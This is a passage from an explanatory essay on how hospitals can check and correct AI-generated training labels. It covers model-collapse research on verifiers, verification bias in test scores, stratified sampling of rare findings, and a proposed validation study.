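A developer may instead use a *verifier*, a person or a second model that accepts or rejects each AI-written record before training. Checking a record usually takes less work than writing a new label. The crude filter that He and colleagues used on X-ray reports helped only modestly, but a verifier with better information could help more.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier has to be in a simple case with two categories. If it keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, a model trained on unlimited data learns the right answers as long as the share of wrong labels before checking is below 1/(1 + ψ/φ). At that threshold, right and wrong labels are equally common among those the verifier keeps, and above it the model learns the opposite of the right answers. For example,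 if the verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones, the model learns the right answers as long as less than two-thirds of the original labels are wrong.

Verification is harder than this suggests because a scribe's errors aren't spread evenly. In the first section's example, half of the travellers had wrong labels. If the rule applies to each group separately, a verifier that can't detect those errors leaves the travellers' labels exactly at the breaking point, however well it does on everybody else's.

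A more capable model isn't always a better verifier. Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries, and got worse results when Llama 3 selected the training examples than when Llama 2 did.

#### Strict verifiers

Sheen and Zhou (October 2026) studied a verifier that has access to the true label and accepts a generated label only if it falls within a set distance of the true one. Stricter checking makes the accepted labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It also favours cases that the old model already predicted well, from which the new model can learn little.

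In their linear model, sufficiently strict checking over repeated rounds steadily shrinks the original error if developers update the whole model. When they update only part of it, as many companies do to save computing power, the error first falls and then rises as the check gets stricter. Some randomness in the generated labels can help, because a few of the random changes correct the old model's mistakes and the verifier keeps those.

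#### Biased verifiers

No hospital has a verifier that is always right. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated training on data filtered by a biased verifier. Early rounds can improve the model because the verifier removes many random errors. But each round also removes records that conflict with the verifier's bias, which moves the next model closer to that bias. If each round closes 20% of the remaining gap, only about 11% of the original gap is left after ten rounds. Stricter filtering changes how fast the model approaches the verifier's bias, but the model still ends up with it.

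If a verifier believes that 30% of clots have a trigger when the real figure is 40%, models trained with that verifier will end up near 30%. The proof of this is for linear regression with no new human data, so a steady supply of human labels should weaken the effect. Keeping the old records may not prevent it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves that a filter with a fixed target eventually pulls the average to that target even when all the old records stay in the file.

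Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off at an error score of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 digits. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

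In a second experiment, a small language model summarised news articles, and the researchers kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model improved for several rounds before it stabilised. Without the filter, it made no real progress.

For a hospital, the evidence a verifier sees probably matters more than its intelligence, because even a very capable verifier can't learn about a flight from a signed note that leaves it out.

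### Labels from independent measurements

Independently measured outcomes are the strongest labels a hospital has, but AI can still influence which patients have one.

| Measurement | What it can settle | How AI can still affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Whether a mole that a doctor removed was cancer | AI advice may help decide which moles doctors remove |
| Laboratory result | The amount of oxygen in a patient's blood | Doctors may not order the test if the notes omit breathlessness |
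| Later outcome | Whether a patient died or came back within 30 days | An AI warning may lead to treatment that changes the outcome |

The last row can make a good warning look like a false alarm. If an AI system correctly suspects a clot and the doctor starts treatment at once, the patient may recover without a scan.

Selective testing distorts test scores as well, which researchers call *verification bias*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have clots, and the AI flags 70 of those 100 and about 90 of the other 900. Doctors scan 90% of the flagged patients and 20% of the rest. The scans find 63 clots among the flagged patients and 6 among the others, so the AI seems to have caught 63 of 69 clots, or 91%, when it actually caught 70%.

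If doctors chose patients for scans at random, the hospital could correct this by dividing each count by the chance of a scan, since 63/0.9 is 70 and 6/0.2 is 30. But doctors scan the patients who look ill, so the unscanned patients probably have fewer clots than the calculation assumes. Scanning everybody would expose healthy people to radiation for no medical benefit. A safer check would be to follow up a random sample of unscanned patients for three months.

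Many labels, such as whether a clot was provoked, have no hard measurement to check them against. Police and social-care records contain even fewer hard measurements than medical records. Body-camera video could settle whether a suspect made a threatening gesture, if the camera was pointed at the suspect.

### Finding enough rare cases

A random sample is a poor way to study a rare finding. If 60 of 10,000 patients have it, a random sample of 400 patients for relabeling will include two or three of them on average, and there is a 9% chance that it will include none.

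*Stratified sampling* divides the records into groups, samples more heavily from groups where the finding is likely, and weights each group's result by the group's size. Suppose the AI flags 100 patients, of whom 40 have the finding, and misses another 20 who have it. Clinicians could relabel all 100 flagged records and 300 of the 9,900 others. They would identify every false alarm, but there is about a 55% chance that the 300 would include none of the missed cases. Even then, the rate among the 9,900 could be as high as about 1%, or 99 missed patients, compared with the 40 the AI found.

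To find what the AI missed, the hospital has to look for evidence that the AI didn't write. It could sample extra records from patients who had the relevant scan, test or prescription but no matching code. This only helps with findings that leave such evidence.

Cases can also be chosen automatically. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends more cases to human labellers when the AI's predictions are more uncertain, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This should make good use of a limited budget. It is less reassuring when the AI is confidently wrong, as an AI scribe may be after leaving a patient's flight out of the record, because those cases are less likely to be checked. Every record therefore needs some chance of selection.

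Stratifying the human sample doesn't remove the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for test scores. In their experiments with leading models, adding AI labels to a stratified human sample rarely did better than doubling that sample.

### How large a sample would settle it

Nobody appears to have tested these corrections on AI-drafted records from a working institution. A hospital could do so in four steps:

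1. Have clinicians blindly relabel 5,000 recent visits from the original evidence. At ten minutes each, this would take about 830 hours.
2. Draw 400 of those visits at random, hide the other human labels, and calculate the corrected share of clots. Repeat this several hundred times. About 95% of the 95% ranges should contain the figure from all 5,000.
3. Train identical models on the raw AI labels, on AI labels corrected with 400 human ones, on the 400 alone, and on all 5,000 human labels. Repeat with 1,600 in place of 400.
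4. Test every model on another 3,000 visits that clinicians have blindly labelled and that played no part in the correction.

If the model trained on corrected labels came within, say, 2 points of the one trained on all 5,000 human labels, both for travellers and for everyone else, correction would be good enough for this task. If it did no better than the model trained on the 400 alone, the AI labels would have added nothing. The hospital would have to run a smaller version of the test whenever the scribe's software changed.

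The number of human labels needed for routine use depends on what the hospital is measuring. To estimate the share of clots to within 1 percentage point, the hospital in the example would need about 2,100 blind labels with the weighted correction, or 3,150 without any AI labels. To estimate a model's detection rate for one finding to within about 5 percentage points, it would need around 300 confirmed cases. If the finding affects 0.6% of patients, getting that many cases would require relabeling 50,000 randomly chosen records, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their cases.
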